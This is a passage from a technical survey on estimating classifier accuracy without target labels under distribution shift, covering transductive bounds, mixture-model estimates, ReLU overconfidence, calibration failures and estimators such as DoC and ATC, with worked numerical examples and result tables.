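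*Optimally Combining Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* describes the budget of Amini and colleagues as looser than its own because it keeps a separate error limit for each classifier. Akshay Balsubramani and Yoav Freund set up the problem as a game over the unlabelled batch. A predictor chooses an answer for every input, and an adversary then chooses the labels that make the predictor's error as high as possible without violating any classifier's limit. The value of the game is an error guarantee for the best combination of the classifiers.

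In the simplest example, three classifiers each make one mistake on three inputs. If they always agree, nothing can reduce the error below 1/3. If the vote on every input is instead two to one, the three minority votes account for all three mistakes, so the majority must always be right and the guaranteed error is zero. The unlabelled predictions are enough to tell these cases apart. The average-error method gives the same answers, since the budget $K$ is 1/3 in the first case and zero in the second.

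In general, the predictor computes a weighted sum $s$ of the classifiers' answers, which are +1 or −1. The weights need not add up to one. The predictor chooses the positive class if $s$ is at least 1 and the negative class if $s$ is at most −1. Otherwise it hedges, choosing the positive class with probability $(1+s)/2$. These probabilities are a defence against the adversary, not calibrated confidences. The adversary's best response on hedged inputs is to pick labels by tossing a fair coin.

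To find the weights, one maximises

$$\sum_i w_i c_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\left[\,|s_j|-1\right]_+ ,$$

where $w_i\ge0$ is the weight of classifier $i$, $c_i$ is one minus twice its error limit, and $s_j$ is the weighted sum on input $j$. If the maximum is $V$, the guaranteed error is $(1-V)/2$. The second term penalises sums beyond 1, so the optimal weights avoid large margins unless the error limits justify them. In another example with six classifiers, the best solution gives no weight to the three most accurate. Those three are identical and share a mistake, whereas the three less accurate classifiers make different mistakes that cancel out.

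Each classifier's error limit is its observed error rate on labelled data plus two allowances for sampling error, one for the labelled set and one for the unlabelled batch. With ten classifiers, 1,000 labelled inputs, 10,000 unlabelled inputs and 95% confidence, these allowances are 5.5 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. The paper applies the same allowances to $c_i$, where they should be twice as large. Both allowances assume that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. Using a separate limit for each classifier can make the guarantee tighter, but it requires every limit to hold on the target.

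### Votes among many classes

With more than two classes, the vote margin no longer determines how many voters are wrong. *Transductive Bounds for the Multi-Class Majority Vote Classifier* (Feofanov, Devijver and Amini, 2019) therefore solves a separate linear program for each kind of confusion, such as melanomas classified as moles. Ten classes require 90 programs. Each program requires the number of inputs from a given true class that received each level of support for a given wrong class, and these counts depend on the missing labels.

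In practice, the researchers use the vote shares as label probabilities. If 60% of the trees in a random forest vote for melanoma, they assign the image a 60% probability of being melanoma. Feofanov and colleagues used this substitution in their 2021 version of the bound, but they call it "optimistic" and note that it requires a well-calibrated model, which for monitoring means one calibrated on the target distribution.

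An operator who accepts this assumption can estimate the error by averaging the vote share of the losing classes, and does not need the bound. In the two-class example, voters split 60–40 on 30% of the inputs and 90–10 on the rest, so the estimated error is 19%. If the predictions in both groups are divided evenly between the classes, the 2021 bound for the same batch is 81%. The bound is this loose because each program can place errors on any input where a class received few votes, including inputs that the vote did not assign to that class. Feofanov and colleagues also note that the bound grows with the number of classes.

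As in the two-class work, the experiments used the bound to choose self-learning thresholds. With 175 labelled MNIST digits, self-learning reached 85.7% accuracy on the unlabelled images, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary random forest.

### Fitting two normal distributions to the scores

The predicted margin doesn't show which class the classifier predicted, although the operator knows this. For two classes, the score $f(x)=z_+-z_-$, the positive class's logit minus the negative class's, includes both pieces of information. Its sign gives the prediction and its absolute value is the predicted margin. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon, 2010) estimates a classifier's average loss from the distribution of this score. It assumes that the target's class shares $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are known and unequal, and that the target scores within each class follow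 a normal distribution.

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Compute the score of every input in the unlabelled batch.
2. Fit the mixture $\pi_+N(\mu_+,\sigma_+^2)+\pi_-N(\mu_-,\sigma_-^2)$ to these scores by maximum likelihood. The shares stay fixed, and the fit chooses the two means and variances.
3. Compute the error from the fitted curves. A positive is misclassified when its score falls below zero, and a negative when its score rises above zero, so

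$$\mathrm{err}_T=\pi_+\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_+}{\sigma_+}\right)+\pi_-\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_-}{\sigma_-}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

Suppose 70% of the inputs are positive and 30% negative, and the fit gives means of 2 and −1, each with variance 1. The classifier then misclassifies $\Phi(-2)=2.3\%$ of the positives and $\Phi(-1)=15.9\%$ of the negatives. The estimated error is $0.7\times0.023+0.3\times0.159$, or about 6.4%.

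This method uses no error rate from the source data. If a new scanner moves the mean score of the negatives from −1 to −0.2, the true error rises to 14.2%, and refitting the mixture to a large new batch would reveal the increase. A transductive bound based on the old voter error could miss it, as could later estimators that reuse a confidence threshold from the source data.

### Why the class shares have to differ

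The proof relies on the fact that a mixture of two different normal distributions determines its components, but not which class each component represents. In the example, positives are known to be the majority, so they must be the component with the larger weight. Swapping the classes would give an estimated error of 93.6%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues show that the fit can estimate the class shares as well, as long as we know which class is more common. They also prove consistency, meaning that as the batch grows, the fitted means and variances converge to the true ones and the estimated loss converges to the true loss. Strictly, the fit also needs a lower limit on the variances, because the likelihood has no maximum if one component can shrink onto a single data point. The theorem covers three common training losses, but the same argument applies to the error rate because it too is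 a continuous function of the fitted parameters.

When the classes have equal shares, swapping the class names gives an equally good fit, so an operator cannot tell an error rate of 6% from one of 94%. The operator could resolve this by assuming the classifier is better than chance. But Balasubramanian and colleagues also calculate that their log-loss estimate becomes less precise as the class shares approach equality.

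The estimates are also less precise when the two components overlap. In simulations, they were less accurate for less accurate classifiers. A monitor based on this method would therefore need the largest batches when the classifier is least accurate.

### The transfer experiments

The researchers tested the method on real shifts using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts sorted into broad topics and subtopics. They trained logistic regression classifiers to separate two broad topics, such as science and computing, and tested them on the same two topics with a different mix of subtopics. Across six pairs of topics, the estimated log-loss differed from the loss calculated with labels by 0.005 to 0.024, or 1% to 4.4%.

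These results are encouraging because the only label information the estimates needed from the test posts was the overall class shares, which ranged from 71% to 83% for the larger class. They are weaker evidence about error rates, because if many scores are close to zero, the log-loss is easy to estimate even when the error rate is not. A classifier that gives both classes equal probability has a log-loss of 0.69 whatever the labels are, and the true log-losses lay between 0.47 and 0.71.

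The method's accuracy also depends on which loss is being estimated. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, estimates of log-loss and hinge loss (the loss used by support vector machines) were accurate to within about 1%. Estimates of exponential loss were much worse, probably because a few extreme scores can dominate it.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained classifiers without labels by minimising the estimated loss. On news stories from the RCV1 collection, this gave a test error of 10%, compared with 7% for ordinary training with labels. When they repeated the training with incorrect class shares, performance declined gradually as the assumed share of positives moved away from the true 30%. This is some evidence that small mistakes in the shares are tolerable, but it concerns the accuracy of the trained classifier, not that of an error estimate.

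### When scores within a class are not normal

The argument for normal scores comes from the central limit theorem. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of many features, such as word counts or pixel values. Such sums tend towards a normal distribution if a few terms don't dominate and dependence between the features is limited. Balasubramanian and colleagues found approximately normal scores on news text, handwritten digits and photographs of faces, both for random weights and for most trained classifiers. The exceptions were classifiers trained with a form of regularisation that sets many weights to zero, which leaves too few terms in the sum for the theorem to apply.

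A deep network's score is also a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer. But those features are trained jointly, so they may depend strongly on each other. A class can also contain distinct groups whose scores form separate peaks, such as the treated and untreated patients in the chest X-ray example.

The researchers recommend checking the assumption by comparing the histogram of unlabelled scores with the fitted mixture, but the two can match even when the estimated error is badly wrong. In the earlier example with 70% positives and 30% negatives, positives making up 3% of the batch could have scores distributed like ordinary negatives, while negatives making up another 3% have scores distributed like ordinary positives. The two changes cancel, leaving the class shares and the histogram unchanged. The mixture would still fit perfectly and the estimated error would still be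 6.4%, but the true error would be 11.3%. The classifier would make most of the added errors with high confidence. Assuming that scores are normally distributed within each class rules out such groups, but only labels could show whether they exist.

### Mixtures for many classes

The multi-class version fits a separate mixture to each class's logit, with one component for every true class. For ten classes, this means ten mixtures of ten components, with 100 means and 100 variances in total. All ten class shares must be known and different from one another, which rules out balanced datasets such as CIFAR-10.

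Even a perfect fit to each logit's distribution would not give the error rate. The losses in the multi-class version add up a separate term for each logit, so they can be computed from these separate distributions. But an error depends on which logit is largest, so the error rate depends on how the logits vary together. To compute it, an operator would have to model the joint distribution of the logits within each class, which requires many more parameters and stronger assumptions.

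### Recalibrating image detectors without labels

A recent method for detecting AI-generated images relies on a similar idea. Detectors trained on the output of one image generator often mistake another generator's images for real photographs, because the new fakes receive lower scores. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a constant from every score, which moves the decision threshold (*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, 2026). They choose the constant using about 100 unlabelled images from the target distribution.

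Their method assumes that the scores of real and fake images form two separate humps, and that a good threshold lies in the valley between them. It estimates the score distribution with a smoothed histogram, so neither hump has to be normal. The basic criterion selects the mean score, which is the point around which the scores balance. The full method adjusts this criterion to give low-confidence scores less influence.

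The mean lies between the humps when the classes are about equally common, the case the mixture method cannot handle. When one class is more common, the mean moves towards that class's hump. In the example with 70% positives, the mean score is 1.1, and using it as the threshold would raise the error from 6.4% to 13.4%.

The theoretical justification for a constant correction is also weak. It assumes that the probability of each new fake image equals its probability under the training fakes multiplied by the same constant. Because both distributions must add up to one, this can hold exactly only if the new fakes come from part of the range of the old ones.

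Yang and colleagues nevertheless report higher average accuracy for all nine detectors they tested on two benchmarks. On one of these, GenImage, the detector RINE improved from 81.8% to 97.6%. The method lowered accuracy on some generators where the detector had been no better than chance. CNNSpot's accuracy on images from the generator BigGAN fell from 50.0% to 38.1%, and FreDect's on images from VQDM fell from 49.9% to 34.9%. The method outputs a threshold but no error rate, so an operator without labels would not see these losses.

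## How distribution shift separates margin from error

The linear program in the previous section needed the voters' error rate on the target, and the mixture estimate needed the target's class shares. Some extra information of this kind is always necessary because, by the result of Garg and colleagues in the first section, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be identified only if $P(y\mid x)$ on the target can be.

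### Why unlabelled inputs do not fix the error rate

One direction of the proof is simple, because anyone who knows $P(y\mid x)$ and the target inputs can compute the error of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two versions of $P(y\mid x)$, $P$ and $P'$, that both fit everything the operator has observed. Consider a classifier that predicts 0 wherever $P$ gives class 1 a higher probability than $P'$ does, and 1 wherever $P$ gives it a lower one. Wherever the two versions disagree, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under $P$ than under $P'$, so its error rate is higher under $P$. The operator cannot tell from the available data which version is true.

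The proof relies on being free to choose the classifier. For a particular network, two versions of the labels may happen to imply the same error rate. An example from Garg and colleagues, with numbers added here, illustrates both possibilities. Each input is a single number. On the source, the two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −1 for class 0 and +1 for class 1. The target inputs come from the same two distributions, with 20% from the one centred at −1 and 80% from the one centred at +1.

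Label shift would explain this if class 1 had become more common. Covariate shift would explain it if inputs on the right had become more common while each input kept its old label probabilities. At $x=0$, for example, the classes are equally likely on the source and stay so under covariate shift, but under label shift class 1 becomes four times as likely as class 0. The table gives the error of two classifiers that predict class 1 above cutoffs of −0.5 and 0, respectively.

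| | Share of class 1 | Error, cutoff −0.5 | Error, cutoff 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Target under covariate shift | 67% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Target under label shift | 80% | 11.5% | 15.9% |

With the cutoff at −0.5, the target inputs and predicted margins are the same under covariate shift and label shift, but the error is 18.2% in one case and 11.5% in the other. An estimator that is right under covariate shift must therefore be wrong under label shift. Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier, but they are equal for the symmetrical cutoff at 0. This exception is little help to an operator, who would need to know the class distributions to recognise it.

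Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not solve the problem. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for prediction sets, which list every label that remains plausible for an input. Suppose a network gives a rare disease a low score on some scans. In one possible target, none of these scans shows the disease, and in another, some do. The source data and the distribution of unlabelled scans are identical in both, so even an unlimited supply of scans could not distinguish the two targets. A rule that lists the disease often enough to be safe in the second target will therefore list it needlessly in the first. The result does not apply if the operator can assume covariate shift, label shift or some other known link between source and target.

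### Margins can change while error stays the same

Some shifts change every margin without affecting a single prediction, like the new camera that halved every pixel value in an earlier example. The network in that example was a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that layers usually add to their weighted sums. Convolutions, pooling, ReLUs and weight matrices all have the property that multiplying their input by a positive number $c$ multiplies their output by $c$. The same is then true of the whole network, so

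$$z(cx)=c\,z(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \hat m(cx)=c\,\hat m(x).$$

The order of the logits stays the same, and so does the prediction.

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, tested this by training networks with and without biases and then darkening the test images. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 had the following accuracy:

| Pixel values multiplied by | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
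|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without biases | 73.82% | 73.82% | 73.82% | 73.82% | 73.82% |
| With biases | 75.37% | 66.72% | 47.27% | 0.21% | 0.10% |

Without biases, accuracy was still 73.82% when every margin was scaled by a factor of 0.0001. With 1,000 classes and almost equal logits, the network's confidence would be close to 0.1% on every image. An operator who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would conclude that the network was no better than chance.

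The network with biases really was doing no better than guessing by then. As an image darkens, its logits approach the values it gives a completely black image, so it ends up predicting the same class for everything. The same change in the inputs can therefore ruin one network's accuracy without affecting another's. Geng and colleagues had to use residual networks without batch normalisation, because it also breaks the exact scaling property. An operator who expects changes in brightness can check how a network responds by darkening labelled source images.

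Brightening is more dangerous than darkening for a monitor with a fixed threshold. With labelling A from the first section as the source data, predicted margins are 4 on 70% of inputs and 1 on the rest. The error rate is 10%, and at a threshold of 2, confident errors make up 1% of inputs. If a new camera divides all pixel values by three, the margins of a network without biases become 1.33 and 0.33. Every input now counts as low-margin, and the bound rises to 100%, which is true but uninformative. If the camera instead multiplies pixel values by three, the margins become 12 and 3. No inputs fall below the threshold, so an operator who assumes that the rate of confident errors is still 1% reports an error of at most 1%. The true error is still 10%, and every error is now a confident error.

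### Error can change while margins stay the same

Under pure concept shift, the labels change but the distribution of inputs does not, as in the first section's example of flipped cat and dog labels. A deployed network is a fixed function, so the distributions of its logits, hidden activations and margins also stay the same, and no statistic computed from them can detect the shift.

Concept shift can come from a change in how people assign labels, even if the world stays the same. Suppose a hospital used to label images with the majority diagnosis of a panel and now uses the reading of a single doctor. If 60% of doctors would call an image melanoma, a prediction of melanoma used to count as correct every time but now counts as correct only 60% of the time.

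Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured what this kind of change does to calibration. The datasets included CIFAR-10H, which has labels from about 51 people for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 people's judgements of how the sentences in each pair relate in meaning. Dogah chose one temperature for each model using ordinary single labels and another using the spread of human answers on half of the test items. On the other half, Dogah used the Brier score, which adds up squared differences, to compare the models' probabilities with the share of people who gave each answer.

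The single-label temperature did worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The difference was only 0.002 to 0.003 for images but 0.045 to 0.134 for language. The temperature that best matched the human answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times the single-label one. At the highest ratio, a predicted margin of 2 should have been 0.57, or odds of 1.8 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. The language results may overstate the effect of changing the labels, because ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous examples, which may be harder than the inputs used to choose the single-label temperature.

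### Confident errors far from the training data

One might hope that a large margin at least indicates that an input resembles the training data. For ReLU networks, moving far enough from the data can have the opposite effect. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that if we multiply almost any input by a growing number $\alpha$, the network's confidence approaches 100%. The proof has three steps:

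1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions. Within a region, each ReLU is either on or off throughout, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them.
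3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k$ for some fixed vector $v_k$ and constant $a_k$. The class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ pulls steadily ahead of the others.

If classes 1 and 2 end up with the highest and second-highest logits, the predicted margin is

$$\hat m(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_1-v_2)\cdot x+(a_1-a_2),$$

which grows without limit. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same vector $v_k$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling does not help, because it divides the margin by a constant while $\alpha$ can be as large as we like. Nothing in the proof depends on what the input shows or whether any of the classes applies to it.

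Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident, which implies a predicted margin of at least 6.9. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Real images have a maximum pixel value, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But after the scaled noise was brought back into the valid range, the networks still had over 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of these images. Columns in a table often have no maximum, and the values in a payment column grow by a factor of 100 if the system starts recording amounts in cents instead of dollars.

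Ordinary images that belong to none of a classifier's classes can also receive high confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, which are not among its classes. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. If house numbers made up a tenth of a batch, confident errors on them would make up 7.8% of the batch.

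Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to be unsure about noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. The share of house-number images above the threshold fell to 11.8%, and test error on CIFAR-10 did not rise. But the share of CIFAR-100 images above the threshold barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%. This training seems to help with some unfamiliar inputs and not others, so an operator would have to test it on the kinds of input the network might receive.

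### How calibration changes under shift

Calibration can fail under much milder shifts than these, even if every input keeps its label probabilities. Calibration on the source only requires confidence to match the average accuracy over all inputs that receive that confidence. Suppose a network has 90% confidence on two equally common kinds of scan and is right on 100% of the first kind and 80% of the second, so it is calibrated on the source. If the target contains only the second kind, its confidence is still 90% but its accuracy is 80%.

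Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large-scale test of this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images with 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions became stronger. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean and slightly distorted images, but calibration error rose significantly under stronger distortion. On advertising data with some category values randomly replaced, temperature scaling produced a worse Brier score than no correction.

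Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several independently trained networks, performed best under strong distortion. Most of the improvement came from the first five networks. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

Garg and colleagues' 2022 experiments show roughly how much calibration loss can distort accuracy estimates based on confidence. After temperature scaling on source data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.4 percentage points on shifted Amazon reviews, 6.0 on natural variants of ImageNet and 8.5 on corrupted ImageNet images. On ENTITY-30, which groups ImageNet's categories into broader classes, the gap averaged 14.3 points when the target data contained the same subtypes of each class as the training data, and 26.3 points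 when it contained new ones. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a batch, so these averages are lower bounds on miscalibration.

The 2025 results of Hekler et al. and Roschewitz et al., described in the first section, show that newer networks still have this problem.

### Harmful and benign shifts

A shift can also improve accuracy. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give a formula that shows when this happens. Let $r(x,y)$ be the probability of an input and its label on the target divided by their probability on the source. If the target contains no combinations that are impossible on the source, the target error is the source average of $r$ over the wrong predictions, counting correct ones as zero. Subtracting the source error gives

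$$\mathrm{err}_T-\mathrm{err}_S=\mathbb{E}_S\big[(r(x,y)-1)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y(x)\neq y]\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Only changes within the mistake region, the set of examples that the classifier gets wrong, affect the result.

Suppose the source error is 10% and a shift moves 5% of the total probability:

- If it moves from examples the classifier gets right to examples it gets wrong, the error rises to 15%.
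- If it moves in the opposite direction, the error falls to 5%.
- If it moves from one group of correctly classified examples to another, the error stays at 10%.

The measured size of the shift is the same in all three cases. It can bound the change in error, here to five points, but it does not show whether the error rises or falls. The operator also cannot locate the mistake region from inputs alone, because whether an example belongs to it depends on the label.

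Nguyen and colleagues' experiments suggest that confidence is sensitive to harmful shifts but also to many harmless ones. They studied prior-fitted networks, which classify rows of a table by taking labelled rows as part of their input instead of being retrained for each task. One of the alarms they compared used the network's softmax confidence, with a threshold set to give 5% false alarms on source data. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points on seven datasets. The alarm went off for at least 96% of test batches on six of them and for 74% on the seventh.

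On the seven datasets where accuracy fell by less than that or rose, the same alarm went off for 22% to 100% of batches. On the Adult Income data, it went off for every batch, although accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. Some of the other alarms may deserve less criticism, since accuracy on one dataset that counts as benign had fallen by 4.4 points, which many operators would want to know about.

### When the margin stays informative

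To see what an operator can still learn from margins, sort the inputs into groups by predicted margin. For group $b$, let $q_S(b)$ and $q_T(b)$ be its share of the source and target inputs, and let $e_S(b)$ and $e_T(b)$ be the error rates within it. Then

$$\mathrm{err}_T-\mathrm{err}_S=\sum_b\big(q_T(b)-q_S(b)\big)e_S(b)+\sum_b q_T(b)\big(e_T(b)-e_S(b)\big).$$

The operator can compute the first sum from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The second sum depends on the target labels, so methods that estimate or bound target error have to assume something about it. When the second sum is small, a given margin goes with about the same error rate as before the shift, so margins remain informative even if the network is not calibrated.

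With labelling A as the source, the error rates are 1.4% at a margin of 4 and 30% at a margin of 1. If a new batch is split evenly between the two margins and these rates still hold, its error rate is 15.7%, up from 10%. A larger share of blurred images might cause such a shift, if blurred images with a margin of 1 are wrong about as often as sharp ones with the same margin.

Covariate shift does not guarantee that the error rate at a given margin stays the same. The untreated chest X-ray patients in the first section could become more common without any change in $P(y\mid x)$, and the error rate among high-margin predictions would rise. The rate at each margin would stay the same if the mix of inputs there did not change in a way that affects errors. For two classes, it would also stay the same if the network's probabilities were correct for every individual target input, which is a much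 stronger condition than calibration on the source. The error rate at margin $\hat m$ would then always be $1/(1+e^{\hat m})$.

Label shift changes the error rate at a given margin, but in a predictable way. In the example with two bell curves, a score of $2x$ is calibrated on the source, so predictions with a margin of 1 are wrong 26.9% of the time for either class. When class 1 grows to 80% of the target, the error rate at that margin falls to 8.4% for predictions of class 1 and rises to 59.5% for predictions of class 0. An operator can therefore still use margins under label shift if they treat the two predicted classes separately and can estimate the new class shares. Similarly, after a pure change of scale in a network without biases, an operator who knows the scale factor can divide the margins by it and use the old error rates.

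No such correction is available for an unknown concept shift or for inputs unlike anything in the source data, because the source labels do not determine the new error rates. The operator then needs some labelled target examples. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples to train a second model that predicts when the deployed one is wrong. The second model can take the difference between the top two probabilities as an input and relearn how it relates to error on the target.

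## Accuracy estimators built on logits and confidence

An operator can estimate accuracy in minutes from the logits of an unlabelled target batch, usually with some labelled source data as well. The methods differ in what they assume in place of the missing target labels. For example, a method may assume that confidence still matches accuracy, or that a threshold chosen on source data still works. Some methods output an accuracy directly, while others output a score that tends to rise and fall with accuracy, and the operator needs labelled shifted datasets to convert that score into a percentage.

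### Predicted margin and confidence

Most of these methods use confidence, written $p_{(1)}$ here, instead of the predicted margin. With two classes the choice hardly matters, because each number determines the other. With $K$ classes, the runner-up has probability $p_{(1)}e^{-\hat m}$ and none of the remaining classes has more, so

$$1-p_{(1)}\;\le\;(K-1)\,e^{-\hat m}.$$

A large margin therefore guarantees high confidence, but the margin required depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, a margin of 4 guarantees a confidence of at least 83%. With 1,000 classes, the same margin allows any confidence from 5% to 98%, depending on how many other classes have logits close to the runner-up's, and guaranteeing 99% requires a margin of about 11.5. Confidence and margin can also rank the same inputs differently, so a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

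### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence over the batch, which requires no source data. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if the classifier is calibrated on the target. The estimate's variance is at most $1/(4n)$ for a batch of $n$ inputs, so with 500 inputs its standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points.

They also derive a confidence interval. Under calibration, each prediction is correct with probability equal to its confidence, and if the predictions are independent, the number of correct ones follows a Poisson binomial distribution. For the batch from the first section, with 700 predicted margins of 4 and 300 of 1, the estimated error is 9.3%, with a 95% interval from about 7.7% to 11.0%. The 10% error under labelling A falls inside this interval, but the 40% error under labelling B is far outside it.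 The interval accounts for random variation in the labels but not for miscalibration, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the estimate is right.

Kivimäki and colleagues then tested this estimator under covariate shift. Two of them work for NannyML, a monitoring company whose software uses it. The team trained seven common classifiers, none of them neural networks, on simulated data with two features, and made hard inputs more frequent without changing any input's label probabilities. For the gradient-boosting classifier XGBoost, average confidence differed from accuracy by 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points in batches of 500 at every level of shift. An estimate cannot get much closer, because chance alone moves the accuracy of such a batch by about a point.

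Logistic regression did much worse. It can only draw a straight boundary, and when the true boundary was a circle, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8% as the shift increased. Average confidence then differed from accuracy by 26.8 points, although recalibration had reduced the calibration error on source data to 0.1%. Covariate shift alone can therefore make the estimate badly wrong if the classifier does not fit the problem well.

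### Difference of confidences

If a network is overconfident by four points on the source, an operator might expect it to be overconfident by about four points on the target too. The difference of confidences (DoC) makes this correction:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_T=\mathrm{acc}_S+\big(\mathrm{conf}_T-\mathrm{conf}_S\big),$$

where $\mathrm{conf}$ is average confidence. With 90% accuracy and 94% confidence on the source and 88% confidence on the target, DoC gives 84%. The estimate is exact if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

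DoC is closer to the true target accuracy than average confidence is whenever the gap between average confidence and accuracy has the same sign on the target as on the source and is more than half as large. Kivimäki and colleagues state that the gap has to grow, but this condition is stricter than necessary. If overconfidence shrinks from four points on the source to three on the target, average confidence is off by three points and DoC by one. On a classifier that is calibrated on the source, the two estimates are the same.

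### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed counting low-confidence inputs instead of averaging confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Choose a score $s$ that should be higher for correct predictions. They used either confidence or the negative entropy $\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$, which takes all the classes into account.
2. On labelled held-out source data, find the threshold $t$ at which the share of inputs scoring below $t$ equals the source error rate.
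3. Report the share of target inputs scoring below $t$ as the target error.

If the source error is 10%, the threshold is the 10th percentile of the source scores. If 20% of the target inputs score below it, ATC estimates a target error of 20%.

To see what this assumes, write the true error as

$$\mathrm{err}_T=P_T[s<t]+P_T[\text{wrong and }s\ge t]-P_T[\text{right and }s<t].$$

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy as the fraction of examples that score above a threshold. This estimate is exact when errors above the threshold are as common as correct predictions below it. ATC chooses the threshold to make them equally common on the source data, but this balance isn't guaranteed on the target data.

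Suppose that 100 of 1,000 source inputs score below the threshold, and that the network misclassifies 60 of these and 40 of the other 900. In a target batch, 200 of 1,000 inputs score below the threshold, so ATC estimates an error of 20%. If the error rates within the two groups are still 60% and 4.4%, the true error is 15.6% and ATC's estimate is too high. The estimate would be right if the two rates had risen to, for example, 75% and 6.25%. ATC therefore suits networks that become overconfident under shift, and is too pessimistic about networks that stay calibrated. This fits a simulation by Kivimäki and colleagues, in which confidence was calibrated by construction and ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy as the shift grew.

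ATC also needs scores that take many different values. In the batch with only two predicted margins, a threshold can put 0%, 30% or 100% of the inputs below it, but not 10%. A nearest-neighbour classifier has the same problem because its confidence comes from the votes of a few neighbours. In the simulations with a straight boundary, ATC was off by 22 to 28 points for this classifier before recalibration, while average confidence was off by about two.

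Like ATC, the first term of a margin bound counts inputs below a threshold, but the proof of the bound does not justify ATC. A margin bound counts true margins on labelled training examples, adds a complexity term and holds for every threshold. ATC counts scores that need no labels, and it uses the one threshold at which the count matches a known error rate.

### An example where the threshold carries over

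Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a small example with two classes and two features. The first feature always identifies the class. Its values are uniformly distributed between $\gamma$ and $c$ for one class and between $-c$ and $-\gamma$ for the other. The second feature, which is spurious, is either $+1$ or $-1$. It usually matches the class on the source, but may match it more or less often on the target. The classifier is linear, with positive weights on both features.

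For a concrete case, let $\gamma=1$ and $c=5$, with a weight of 1 on the first feature and 2 on the second. Now consider the score in favour of the correct class:

- When the spurious feature matches the class, the score lies between 3 and 7, and the classifier is always right.
- When it does not match, the score is spread evenly between −1 and 3, and the classifier is wrong on the quarter of inputs with a score below zero.

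With its threshold at a predicted margin of 0.5, ATC estimates the error rate as the share of inputs with scores between −0.5 and 0.5. A quarter of the mismatched inputs have scores in this range, and a quarter are misclassified. None of the matched inputs are in this range or misclassified. ATC's estimate is therefore correct for any mix of the two groups. When 20% of inputs are mismatched, the estimate and the true error are both 5%, and when 60% are mismatched, both are 15%.

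The proof depends on the scores being evenly spread, so that the errors between −1 and −0.5 offset the correct predictions between 0 and 0.5. If the first feature ranges only from 1 to 2.25 on the target, the mismatched inputs have scores between −1 and 0.25. The classifier is wrong on 80% of them, but only 60% have margins below the threshold. If 60% of the inputs are mismatched, the true error is 48%, but ATC's estimate is 36%. Garg and colleagues point out this kind of failure.

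### Errors by type of shift

The same paper compares the estimators on a large set of real and artificial shifts. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for DenseNet image classifiers after temperature scaling on source data. Nonliving-26 groups ImageNet categories into 26 broader classes.

| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
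|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Nonliving-26, same subtypes | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

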